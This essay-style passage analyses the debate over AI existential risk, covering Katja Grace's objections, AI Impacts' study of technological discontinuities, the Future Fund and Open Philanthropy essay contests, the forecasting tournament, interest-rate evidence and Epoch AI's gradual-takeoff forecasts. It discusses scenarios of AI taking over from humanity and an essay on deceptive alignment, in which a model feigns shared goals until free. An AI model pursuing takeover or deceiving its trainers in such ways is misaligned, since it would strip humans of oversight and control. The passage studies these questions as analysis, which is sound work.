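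She concedes that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing stored knowledge and at coordinating. The agents at OpenAI did pool what they had learned, despite being sandboxed. But power in a society also depends on pay, property and legal rights, which people may withhold from machines. If the proceeds of an AI's work go to its owner, the AI has no obvious way to accumulate wealth.

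Grace thinks any comparison of AI agents with humans has to include the tools humans use. An art-making agent would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 who used an image generator. If the gap stays that small, employers may give important jobs to a slightly slower team of people with software, because they can't verify an AI agent's values.

Grace also points out that taking over the world is hard. She says ruling the universe would help her find good romance if it took no effort or resources, but it would take so much of both that the idea is laughable. Takeover would presumably be easier for an AI, but the argument requires it to be so much easier that it goes from absurd to obviously the best plan, and she knows of no one who has shown that.

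Jenner and Treutlein answer these points together. They accept for the sake of argument that a slightly superhuman AI may be no match for humanity, but reply that people will go on to build stronger ones. Grace had observed that some tasks, such as making forks, leave little room to improve on human performance. Jenner and Treutlein respond that there is plenty of room for improvement in taking over the world.

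Moving the argument to later and stronger systems gets around most of her objections, but it doesn't account for humanity's own progress. In the discussion under their reply, a commenter recalled that 168 soldiers began the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire. A modern force could conquer that empire with far fewer, yet no single soldier today could seize even a small city. People will get better at controlling AI too, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. One of the two authors agreed that the reply had not dealt with this well. He fell back partly on fast takeoff, in which society would have no time to adapt, and partly on a slow loss of control, in which people own the whole economy on paper but find it harder and harder to get what they want from it.

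### Sudden jumps in the history of technology

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how fast AI would advance. People who expect a fast takeoff often point to a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Grace answers that technology has long helped people improve technology, and that such a loop can be slow. AI Impacts had by then spent years studying a related question, how often technologies have jumped far ahead of their past trends.

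Various contributors worked on the project from at least 2015 to 2019 and gathered about ninety suggestions of possible leaps, many from personal contacts and from questions posted on Facebook and Quora. They measured each leap by how many years early the progress came (AI Impacts, 2019). For example, if a quantity that had been rising by 2 units a year suddenly rose by 240, the leap would be worth 120 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a leap of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything bigger large. It calls a leap robust if it clearly departs from the earlier trend.

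The finished study covers 21 cases and 38 trends, though AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts 37 trends. Twenty of the trends contain at least one leap worth ten years or more, and fifteen contain a large one. The researchers counted 88 leaps, 39 of them large. Grace reports that only ten events were both large and robust, and would be surprised if closer study added or removed more than three.

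AI Impacts reported at least one large, robust leap in 32 percent of the trends it studied. The researchers deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain leaps, so the figure is too high for technology in general, and AI Impacts (2015) treats it as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an independent check posted on LessWrong, found big leaps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposed that a third of those might pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8 percent.

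The 32 percent figure covers each trend's whole history, and some of those histories are very long. As a hypothetical example, suppose a trend lasts 200 years and has a one-in-three chance of containing a large leap, with every decade equally likely. The chance of a leap in any particular decade is then about 2 percent. The decade in which AI reaches human level may not be typical, but expecting a leap then requires a reason specific to AI, because history alone makes one unlikely. The ten large leaps found do show that such leaps sometimes happen.

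A fast takeoff also doesn't require a leap. AI could improve smoothly and still go from roughly human level to far beyond it in a few months if the trend were steep enough. In a field that has barely moved for centuries, a leap equal to a hundred years of progress may be too small to threaten anyone. I consider the studies modest evidence against the fastest scenarios, in which one breakthrough puts a single system far ahead of everything else, and almost no evidence about the slower ones.

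### Corporations

To test the argument as a whole, Grace rewrites it with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, can do far more than any individual, and seek power. By the same reasoning, they should have taken control of the future from humans. They do cause problems, but people and governments mostly keep these under some kind of control. A defender might answer that corporations consist of humans, or that they aren't smart or coherent enough. Grace says the original argument would then have to mention those features, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

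Jenner and Treutlein respond to her request by arguing that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than all of humanity, because it contains a relatively small number of people, who have great difficulty coordinating and only partly share its aims. They don't expect AI systems to face such tight limits.

This exchange is close to settled. The argument had a gap, and a premise about how far AI can outgrow human organizations fills it. Whether that premise is true is a separate question, and again one of degree. Grace told van der Merwe and Stafforini, in an interview for their newsletter, Future Matters, that the objection shows only that the case as written is insufficient, not that bad things won't happen. She found it plausible that AI will create agents more powerful than any corporation, with goals just as badly matched to ours. She complained that people around her tend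 to treat a force as either infinitely strong or absent, when almost every part of such an argument needs numbers.

### What Grace herself believed

In that interview, a few months after the essay, van der Merwe and Stafforini asked for her own estimate of the chance of doom from AI. She said 7 percent, which she got by assigning a probability to each part of the argument and combining them. When she simply guessed, her answer was similar, or maybe 10 percent, but she worried that the first answer had anchored her. She also trusted herself less on this subject than on others because of the social pressure to hold certain beliefs about it. She said her views had changed "embarrassingly little" since she joined the community in 2009, when she was very uncertain, although she probably felt more worried because AI was advancing faster than she had expected.

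She later gave a higher figure. *AI Probability Trees*, the write-up of an interview about what might happen by 2040, contains her estimates step by step:

- She put the chance of AI tools good enough to run a civil service department with a hundredth of the staff at 50 percent.
- If such tools exist, there was a 70 percent chance that AI agents control most AI resources.
- There was a 90 percent chance that those agents achieve their goals.
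- The chance that most of the resources then serve bad goals was 50 percent.
- Policy had a 25 percent chance of delaying all this by ten years, which would remove 30 percent of the harm.

The first four numbers multiply to 15.8 percent. The policy estimate removes 7.5 percent of that (0.25 × 0.30), leaving 14.6 percent, which the write-up rounds to 15. Its list of possible outcomes adds up to 112 percent, apparently because it lists "saved by policy" as 12 percent instead of the 1.2 percent the inputs give.

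Grace originally put the chance of bad goals at 25 percent, then raised it to 50 because the outputs seemed too low overall. Her first number would have given 7.3 percent, almost exactly what she had told Future Matters. Half of the 15 percent estimate therefore comes from one input that she adjusted to suit the result. Her objections about faces and small differences in values concern that same input. Anyone can work backwards like this, and she was open about it, but it makes the 15 percent weak evidence that she no longer found her objections persuasive.

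Grace also acted as if she was worried. On 22 December 2022, less than four months after the date on her list of objections, Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who fear a machine that will annihilate humanity should at least consider not building it. AI Impacts (2022) described the essay as a reply to "18 or so reasons" for dismissing the idea. She pointed to human gene editing and nuclear energy as technologies that societies had held back over ethical or safety concerns. In the comments, according to van der Merwe and Stafforini, Carl Shulman compared the proposal to climate activists in 1950 demanding an immediate ban on car sales because they couldn't get money for renewable energy. He argued that neither governments nor the public yet supported much milder measures.

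In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a podcast from this period, Grace said that AI will bring an enormous supply of mental labor and also something like new alien minds. If much of that labor goes to those minds, she said, "that's where the giant risk is".

Grace's sixteen objections test the argument for AI catastrophe, but she remained worried, so the essay doesn't reach a skeptical conclusion. She does doubt that anyone should be confident of catastrophe, which puts her at odds with some prominent people in her own community. But a donor who put the danger at 10 percent would have found little in the essay to resent, and in her next major essay she argued for more caution than many people who share the donors' fears were ready to support. The essay is therefore weaker evidence that safety-motivated funders tolerate dissent than its title suggests.

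Grace's later work still presents both the case for worry and the objections to it. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) covers much more than the basic argument. For example, AI might speed up the invention of other lethal technologies, or bring change so fast that people no longer have time to make real choices. It might also give some humans the power to create a future that others would find catastrophic. Grace and Young warn that the ten arguments often describe the same disaster in different terms, so they can't be counted as ten separate risks. One argument appeals to the judgment of experts, whose median estimates of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment frequently fall between 0.4 and 5 percent. The counterargument given is that none of the relevant groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

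Every argument on the page comes with at least one counterargument, and several of these repeat points from the 2022 essay, such as the observation that elephants have not conquered insects. Grace and Young also return to the comparison with corporations, writing that somebody needs to explain why corporations aren't an existential risk, although Jenner and Treutlein had offered an explanation two years earlier. In May 2026, in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, Grace (2026) recommended a podcast that a journalist had made from what she called "my case for AI x-risk". She was thrilled with it, and said that writing a short account of her own was an incredibly high priority that she kept putting off.

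## Prizes and grants for disagreement: the 2023 essay contest and the forecasting tournament

The AI Alignment Forum lists Grace's objections under its tag for the *Future Fund Worldview Prize*, a contest that offered up to $1.5 million for changing the Future Fund's mind. The fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grantmaker, collapsed with his exchange before it could award any prizes. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 and gave most of the prizes to essays that made the danger look smaller or further off. It also gave a prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament with a similar message, and paid for the institute's later work. A funder that rewards disagreement is probably not dictating conclusions, but it may still ignore the arguments it rewards.

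### The Future Fund's offer

Nick Beckstead, who wrote the fund's announcement in September 2022, saw three ways its plans might be wrong. The whole concern with AI might be "a misguided sideshow", the fund might need to focus on AI even more, or it might be working on the wrong parts of the problem. He strongly suspected that at least one of these was true, and which ones were true would affect how the fund spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

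He therefore published his own probabilities, which he treated as fair betting odds, and the amount he would pay anyone who changed them. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would transform the economy about as much as cheap software able to do any human job.

| Question | Beckstead's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or a drastically curtailed future through loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% |
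| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% |

The fund would have paid $1.5 million for an argument that moved either of the top two estimates below 3 percent or above 75 percent. On those questions, an author could earn as much by raising the fund's estimate of the risk as by lowering it.

Beckstead acknowledged that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake, so he planned to have superforecasters chosen by Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, review some of the entries independently. If they found that the fund had wrongly passed over a major entry, its author could receive $200,000 or more. After FTX filed for bankruptcy, Beckstead added a note in a personal capacity saying that the fund was very unlikely to pay any of the prizes.

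### How Open Philanthropy ran its contest

Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, called their contest the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's. They hoped its "(much smaller) prizes" would encourage people to publish what they had already begun to write. Authors had until 31 May 2023 to answer one of two questions:

1. What is the probability that AGI is developed by 1 January 2043?
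2. If AGI is developed by 2070, what is the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system?

The judges were Open Philanthropy employees. Open Philanthropy kept their names secret so that nobody could write for a particular judge. Some worked on global health and had no AI program to defend. The judges' estimates ran from about 10 to 45 percent on the first question and from about 5 to 50 percent on the second, according to Open Philanthropy (2023).

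After a blind screening for good faith, the panel was to pick at least 24 finalists and then six winners. Considerations that changed a judge's beliefs counted for 67 percent of the score, and clearer concepts for the other 33 percent. An essay could win without changing anyone's estimate, for example by identifying a question the disagreement depended on. The prizes were two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), a grant record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, confirms the total of $225,000, which is less than half of one large Future Fund prize.

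Open Philanthropy did not copy Beckstead's outside jury. Entrants who suspected the staff of protecting their own program had nobody else to appeal to.

### Five of the winning essays

Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions. One first prize went to an essay on interest rates. Of the other five winning essays, four argued for a lower estimate of some part of the danger, and Zach Freitas-Groff's had a mixed result.

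Quintin Pope won the other first prize for *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities that outpaces the methods for controlling it. People who expect one often argue that evolution built brains slowly, and those brains then produced civilization very quickly by evolutionary standards, so training might likewise produce something inside an AI that improves far faster than the training itself. Pope replied that evolution was unusually handicapped because most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and the genes barely change. Human progress sped up once culture let each generation keep what the previous one had learned. AI developers have no comparable loss to eliminate, because training stores what a system learns directly in the network they keep. Pope accepted that AI could still advance quickly in other ways,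 such as by helping with AI research. Soon after the award, a critic objected that his essay misdescribed evolutionary history. Even if the critic is right, one leap by one species is weak evidence for a forecast about machines. The essay lowers the estimated danger from a sudden leap, but not from gradual loss of control.

Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, took up the possibility Grace had left open, that a system might pretend to share human goals until it is free to pursue its own. Wheaton argued that this requires the system to acquire a long-term goal of its own, and to understand how training could change it, before it learns what its trainers want. He expected the opposite order, because a model that has read an enormous amount of human writing should understand instructions early, and training then rewards it directly for following them. If his figure of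 under 1 percent were right, it would remove a large part of the danger. But he deliberately left out systems that pursue the training reward itself, which he considered a much more plausible source of risk.

Michael Cohen argued in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a system which only learns to imitate people would probably do what people do, and so would not exterminate them. Most counterarguments depend on some part of the imitator developing its own aims and taking control of its behavior, which he found implausible. His conclusion is reassuring about imitators but less so about AI in general, because developers want systems that outperform people and also train them by rewarding success.

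In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates concluded that we are more likely to live in a low-risk world than the usual estimates suggest. Many of those estimates multiply the probabilities of several steps, but each probability is itself uncertain. Suppose an argument has two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 percent, independently of the other. Each step averages 50 percent, so the usual estimate of the danger is 25 percent. The four possible combinations give 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent, so the danger is below 10 percent in three cases out of four. The average is still 25 percent, however, and a donor deciding how much to spend should use the average. Bates's method is more useful for choosing what to study, because it shows the value of finding out which of the four cases is real.

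*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) looks for reference classes, or groups of comparable past cases, to supply a starting probability. Depending on the class, it gives AGI a 5 to 60 percent chance of controlling the resources that humans control now, with a mean of about 16 to 26 percent. Freitas-Groff said afterwards that the exercise had made him think extinction itself less likely but AI more important, and that he was about as worried as before that humans would lose control over resources. He also said his final estimates were higher than those from the reference classes. The essay is hard to classify as reassuring if a permanent loss of control counts as a catastrophe.

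### What interest rates might reveal about AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) based their first-prize essay on the idea that the bond market could be used to forecast AI, as experts and superforecasters are. They considered "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and asked how people would behave if they expected it soon.

Investors who expect AI to make them very rich have reason to save less and borrow more, because a dollar saved today will hardly matter to them later. So do investors who expect AI to kill everyone, because nobody will be left to spend the savings. Borrowers then have to offer higher interest to attract the savings that remain, so either expectation should raise real interest rates (interest rates after inflation).

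Economists summarize the relationship in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of the economy. ρ measures how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they will be dead, and σ measures how strongly they want to keep their consumption even over time.

With σ = 1, a dollar is worth half as much to a person who consumes twice as much. Someone who saves a dollar for a year gets back 1 + *r* dollars. Each of those dollars is worth less by a factor of 1 + ρ because the saver had to wait, and by a further factor of 1 + *g* because the saver is richer. The market settles where the return offsets this loss, at 1 + *r* = (1 + ρ)(1 + *g*), which is close to the rule above when the rates are small. If ρ is 1 percent and growth is 2 percent, the real rate is about 3 percent. If everyone knew that growth was about to reach 30 percent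 a year, the real rate would be about 31 percent. In the data that the three men used, real rates had never gone above 5 percent.

They used a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive by Ajeya Cotra, whose work Open Philanthropy lists among the research that broadly represents its panel's views. In smoothed form, the forecast puts the chance of arrival at 2 percent in each year until 2030, 3 percent in each year through 2036 and 4 percent in each year through 2052. They borrowed Beckstead's 15 percent for the chance that AI then exterminates humanity. If it doesn't, growth in their model jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year. The model predicts a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent if there is no prospect of transformative AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent.

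A reader can check the size of this effect by making the extreme assumption that transformative AI would certainly kill everyone. A 30-year bond is then worth something only if the technology fails to arrive for 30 years, and the chance of that is

0.98⁸ × 0.97⁶ × 0.96¹⁶ ≈ 0.37.

Investors would pay only 37 percent of what they would otherwise pay for the bond. Over 30 years, that discount equals about 3.4 percent a year, since 0.37 × 1.034³⁰ ≈ 1. Combined with the original 2.8 percent, this gives about 6.3 percent, the rate Chow and colleagues report for this case.

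If AI were certain to be safe, the predicted rate would be 5.8 percent, only half a percentage point away from the rate if doom were certain. The difference is small because if growth reaches 30 percent 20 years before the bond matures, consumption grows about 190-fold in that time, and the payout is worth almost as little to its owner as if the owner had died. The essay therefore lowers the estimated danger only by suggesting that AI will come later, and it contains no evidence that AI would be safe when it came.

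The timing makes much more difference to the result:

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The bottom two rows are the essay's best evidence. Actual rates were nowhere near those levels, so bond investors as a group were not planning for transformative AI within ten years. The top rows are less informative because, even with no AI, the model predicts a rate 1.2 points higher than the real one, and an error of that size could easily obscure a half-point effect. Chow and colleagues answer that readers should look at how much AI changes the rate in the model, not at the level of the rate. That is reasonable, but nobody can observe what rates would have been in a world without AI. The Open Philanthropy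 judge least worried about timing, whose estimate was about 10 percent by 2043, had little reason to revise it after reading the essay.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also checked whether real rates and growth had moved together in the past. Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, they found that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They warned that the data points overlap and are not independent. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version published that November, added forecasters' inflation expectations from 89 countries and found similar results. They thanked an MIT fund and the Institute for Humane Studies for financial support, so this skeptical work also had backers other than safety-motivated donors.

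They argued that either the market is right and transformative AI is probably decades away, or it is wrong and investors are passing up large profits. A three-percentage-point rise in interest rates would cut the value of privately held US government bonds by about $2 trillion, with roughly half of the loss in the long-term bonds most relevant to the argument. Paul Christiano, the co-founder of AI Impacts, had written that he was betting against 30-year bonds.

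### Can anyone profit from being right?

The strongest reply is that well-informed investors would not necessarily correct the price. If an asset pays $100 on the day after transformative AI arrives, its last owner will be either dead or too rich for the money to matter, so nobody should want to be the last owner. Nobody should want to be the second-to-last owner either, since there will be no buyer, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier owner, back to the present. A bet on rising interest rates has a similar flaw, because it pays off only if many other people start to expect transformative AI early enough for the investor to enjoy the money.

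An investor who expects AI soon can still respond by spending more, but world savings are so large that even billionaires could not consume enough to move interest rates. Tens of millions of ordinary savers would have to change their plans. If this is right, interest rates mostly reflect the expectations of people with retirement accounts and are weak evidence of what the best-informed investors think. Those investors can instead buy shares in chipmakers and AI companies, which offer higher returns if AI advances and society survives.

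Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They pointed out that the market would eventually correct itself unless AI took over practically overnight, and that either way, a person who expects doom can borrow cheaply today. But a few people borrowing cheaply doesn't correct the market price. The reply doesn't undermine their economics, but it weakens the inference from low interest rates to distant AI. Most savers in 2022 were indeed not preparing for transformative AI, but hardly anyone had claimed otherwise.

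Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, suggested that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. AI might invent goods so much better than today's that a dollar would buy more satisfaction in the future. People would then want to save more, and interest rates would fall.

Later evidence has made the direction look even less certain. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025, revised July 2026) studied US government bonds around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner. In the simplest version of the theory, investors should have pushed yields up after such releases.

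Andrews and Farboodi offer several explanations. Investors may have come to expect slower growth in consumption, or to think that extinction and limitless abundance were both less likely. AI may also shift wealth toward rich households that save more, or make government debt look safer by improving public finances. They say their data can't settle the matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) complicates it further, since yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. If good news about AI can lower yields, then low yields are poor evidence that investors dismiss AI. Thirty releases are a small sample, though, and small reactions to new models may differ from how markets would react if investors became convinced that extinction or 30 percent growth was near.

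### The forecasting tournament

Separately from the essay prizes, Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its write-up of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament specifically, but in December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, it recommended two grants to the institute worth $6.3 million over three years.

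The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages designed to reward accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's reasoning before giving their final forecasts.

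For the long-run questions, the organizers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction and 2100 is too far away for most payments to motivate anyone. This gave participants a reason to understand the other side, but it could also reward them for accurately predicting mistaken forecasts.

The tournament used "catastrophe" for an event that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. That leaves out a peaceful but permanent loss of control. The median forecasts for the period up to 2100 were:

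| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |

The AI experts thought extinction by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results, explains that the organizers had expected discussion and prize money to bring the groups closer to agreement, but that this mostly didn't happen.

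The gap has at least two plausible explanations. The experts may know things about AI that generalists miss, or people who already feared AI may be more likely to become experts on it. The second explanation is hard to dismiss, because about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with about 9 percent of the superforecasters. The superforecasters had earned that title by answering questions about the next few months or years, which is little preparation for estimating the chance of extinction by 2100.

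In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned. The median skeptic gave AI about a 0.1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant about 20 percent. Weeks of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Much of the disagreement was about how soon AI would be dangerous rather than whether it would be, and the groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median skeptic gave about a 30 percent chance that AI would by then have caused extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the median concerned participant about 40 percent.

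### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-run questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. Both groups did badly on AI, however, and according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters underestimated its progress most.

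Three of the questions asked how well language models would score on competition mathematics, exam questions from dozens of subjects, and reading comprehension of long passages. The experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent respectively to the results that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent. In July 2025, AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance by then, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent.

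These misses weaken the challenge that Open Philanthropy had rewarded. The people least worried about AI were also the most surprised by its progress. Anyone who doubted the danger because strong AI seemed far off should now doubt it less. But a forecaster can be wrong about mathematics scores and still be right that capable machines won't kill everyone. The institute also found no clear link between accuracy on the short-run questions and estimates of long-run risk. The results therefore give little reason to adopt the experts' 3 percent instead.

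In 2025 the institute began surveying a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI several times a year. In the first rounds the superforecasters and experts mostly agreed. Where they differed, the experts usually expected faster progress, as they had in 2022. The median expert still expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

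### Did the funder change its mind?

When Schukraft announced the winners, he wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument and sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected. He also warned other researchers against treating the winning entries as a guide to what Open Philanthropy would fund. He did not report that any entry had changed a judge's estimate or led to a different grant.

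Some readers thought the list of winners meant that Open Philanthropy had become less worried about AI, and one was upset that it would send such a signal just as the problem was becoming urgent. The contest's organizer answered that the entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He said the panel had been looking for the best challenges to its own view, so it was no surprise that the winners were more skeptical than the funder. For the same reason, the six winning essays, of which five or six were reassuring, are not a fair sample of what careful people conclude about AI.

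One reading is that Open Philanthropy sincerely wanted to find its mistakes. It published its judges' estimates beforehand, included staff from outside its AI program and gave one of its top prizes to people who thought it might be expecting AI decades too early. The grants to the Forecasting Research Institute support this reading better than the contest does, because they were 84 times as large as the institute's prize and paid for years of further work. It isn't clear whether Open Philanthropy knew the tournament's results when it recommended the grants. If it did, it chose to support people who had just produced an unwelcome finding, which a funder that selects grantees for agreement would avoid. Otherwise, it was still willing to pay for forecasts that could easily turn out reassuring.

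The less flattering reading is that the prizes cheaply bought the funder a reputation for open-mindedness. Together they cost $300,000, one percent of what Moskovitz and Tuna gave OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017. The funder's own employees judged the essays, without the outside check that Beckstead had planned, and no decision is publicly known to have changed as a result.

Unchanged spending is weaker evidence of a closed mind than it seems. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction implies about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, so a donor could accept that estimate and still spend heavily on prevention. The judges' own estimates after the contest would have been more revealing. Open Philanthropy published the range of their estimates beforehand and could easily have done so again afterwards.

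## Epoch AI and the case for gradual AI progress

Some researchers at Epoch AI doubted a fast takeoff. Unlike most superforecasters, they measured AI progress as their job. Three of them, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, later founded Mechanize. They expect AI to speed up economic growth about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but they doubt there will be a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems in a few data centers keep improving their own algorithms on much the same hardware and leave everyone else behind.

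### An economy that grows by 30 percent a year

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, asked whether AI that can do most human work would make the world economy grow by more than 30 percent in a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. They thought that if such AI arrives this century, growth that fast is about as likely as not to follow before the century ends, and they called estimates below 20 percent unreasonably low. Open Philanthropy funded the review, which gave a higher estimate than the 30 percent chance that its own analyst, Tom Davidson, had tentatively given in 2021.

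Their main argument is that labor is the one important input that money can't quickly multiply. If AI systems can do the work, part of each year's output can buy more of them, and they then produce more output and more new ideas. Although ideas get harder to find, in a standard growth model this process still speeds up as long as doubling all the machines and AI workers raises output by about 60 percent.

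Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated the cost of an AI worker. At 2023 prices, about $15,000 of hardware could match one common estimate of the human brain's computing power. If AI software used that computing power as well as a brain does, saving a fifth of output would be enough for explosive growth, even without new inventions. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices if the estimate is ten times higher.

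Partial automation could also produce a large one-time jump. Suppose AI makes every task almost free except for a fraction *f*, and people and equipment move to the tasks that remain. Output then rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ),

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly one task substitutes for another. The further ρ is below zero, the more the slowest tasks hold back everything else. If *f* is 0.1 and ρ is −1, output rises a hundredfold. Removing the drag from the automated tasks accounts for a factor of ten, and putting ten times as many people and machines on each remaining task accounts for another ten. If *f* is 0.25 and ρ is −2, output rises only eightfold. A hundredfold rise would average more than 30 percent a year only if it took less than about 18 years.

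They considered nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and customers who prefer to deal with people, and judged each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. On regulation, for example, they noted that England once banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers carried the technology abroad.

The review treats the difficulty of making AI do what people want mainly as an obstacle to growth, because companies won't give important work to a system they can't trust. Erdil and Besiroglu thought there was too little evidence to assume, as many who fear AI do, that a system with bad goals would hide them at first. If AI misbehaved early and openly, its owners would have selfish reasons to slow down.

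### Why Erdil expected the change to take decades

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI could do nearly all remote work, with a 30 percent chance of it happening within ten. By 2025, most people in AI expected this much sooner. Erdil thought that forecasters were extrapolating from a vague impression of how clever AI had become, and he preferred to extrapolate from revenue.

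Americans who could do their jobs from home together earn about $7.4 trillion a year. Erdil guessed that the worldwide figure was $20 trillion, and he assumed that an AI industry able to do all this work would earn roughly that much. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would reach $20 trillion in annual revenue in seven or eight years if its revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate. But since early 2023 its annual rate of revenue had grown by a roughly constant amount, about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion.

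Erdil chose an intermediate assumption, that the growth rate falls by about 30 percent with every doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the seventh takes more than eight years, and all seven take about 26 years, compared with seven years at a constant growth rate. He cited the internet industry, where revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

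He reached a similar date by estimating computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but less than ten times faster at recent office-style tasks such as researching a question online. He therefore expected the first AI systems to do all remote work to need at least as much computing power as the brains they replace. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data center chips together had about 1/2,000 of the computing power he estimated for the world's human brains. They would catch up in about 20 years if chips kept getting cheaper and the world spent up to $10 trillion a year on them.

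These calculations assume that nothing suddenly speeds up AI progress. If AI systems could take over AI research long before they could do other remote work, revenue would give little warning of the speedup. Erdil accepted this, and much of his forecast therefore depends on whether AI research can be automated that early.

### Ordinary work before research

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Erdil and Barnett, disputes the view, often expressed by leaders of AI companies, that AI will change the world mainly through scientific research. US labor productivity rose by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about one fifth of that growth, or 0.4 percentage points, to spending on research and development, and about half to investment in buildings and equipment. The economy also spends around 20 times as much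 on labor in general as on research labor, so the owner of an AI that could do any job would earn far more by having it do ordinary work than research.

They also think people underestimate how many skills research requires. They took 14 tasks from an official list for medical scientists and judged that reasoning and writing alone would suffice for six, only one of which was among the five most important. They expect that by the time AI can do the other tasks, such as handling toxic materials and directing long studies, it will have taken over a large share of ordinary jobs.

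They call the result a "general automation explosion". Waves of job losses would come before AI transformed science or made the economy grow explosively, and almost everyone would notice them. Voters and governments would then face the most powerful systems after years of experience with weaker ones, rather than being surprised by a secret project in a data center.

The productivity evidence shows where the economic value lies, but it is less informative about takeoff. A small, poorly paid activity could still start an intelligence explosion if it produces better researchers. Medical scientists are also a poor stand-in for AI researchers, who do most of their work on computers. Erdil and Barnett did treat AI research separately, relying on the claims that new ideas get harder to find and that AI researchers need computing power for experiments.

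### When AI research speeds itself up

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, surveyed ways of measuring how research effort turns into progress. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies their results to AI and begins with an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

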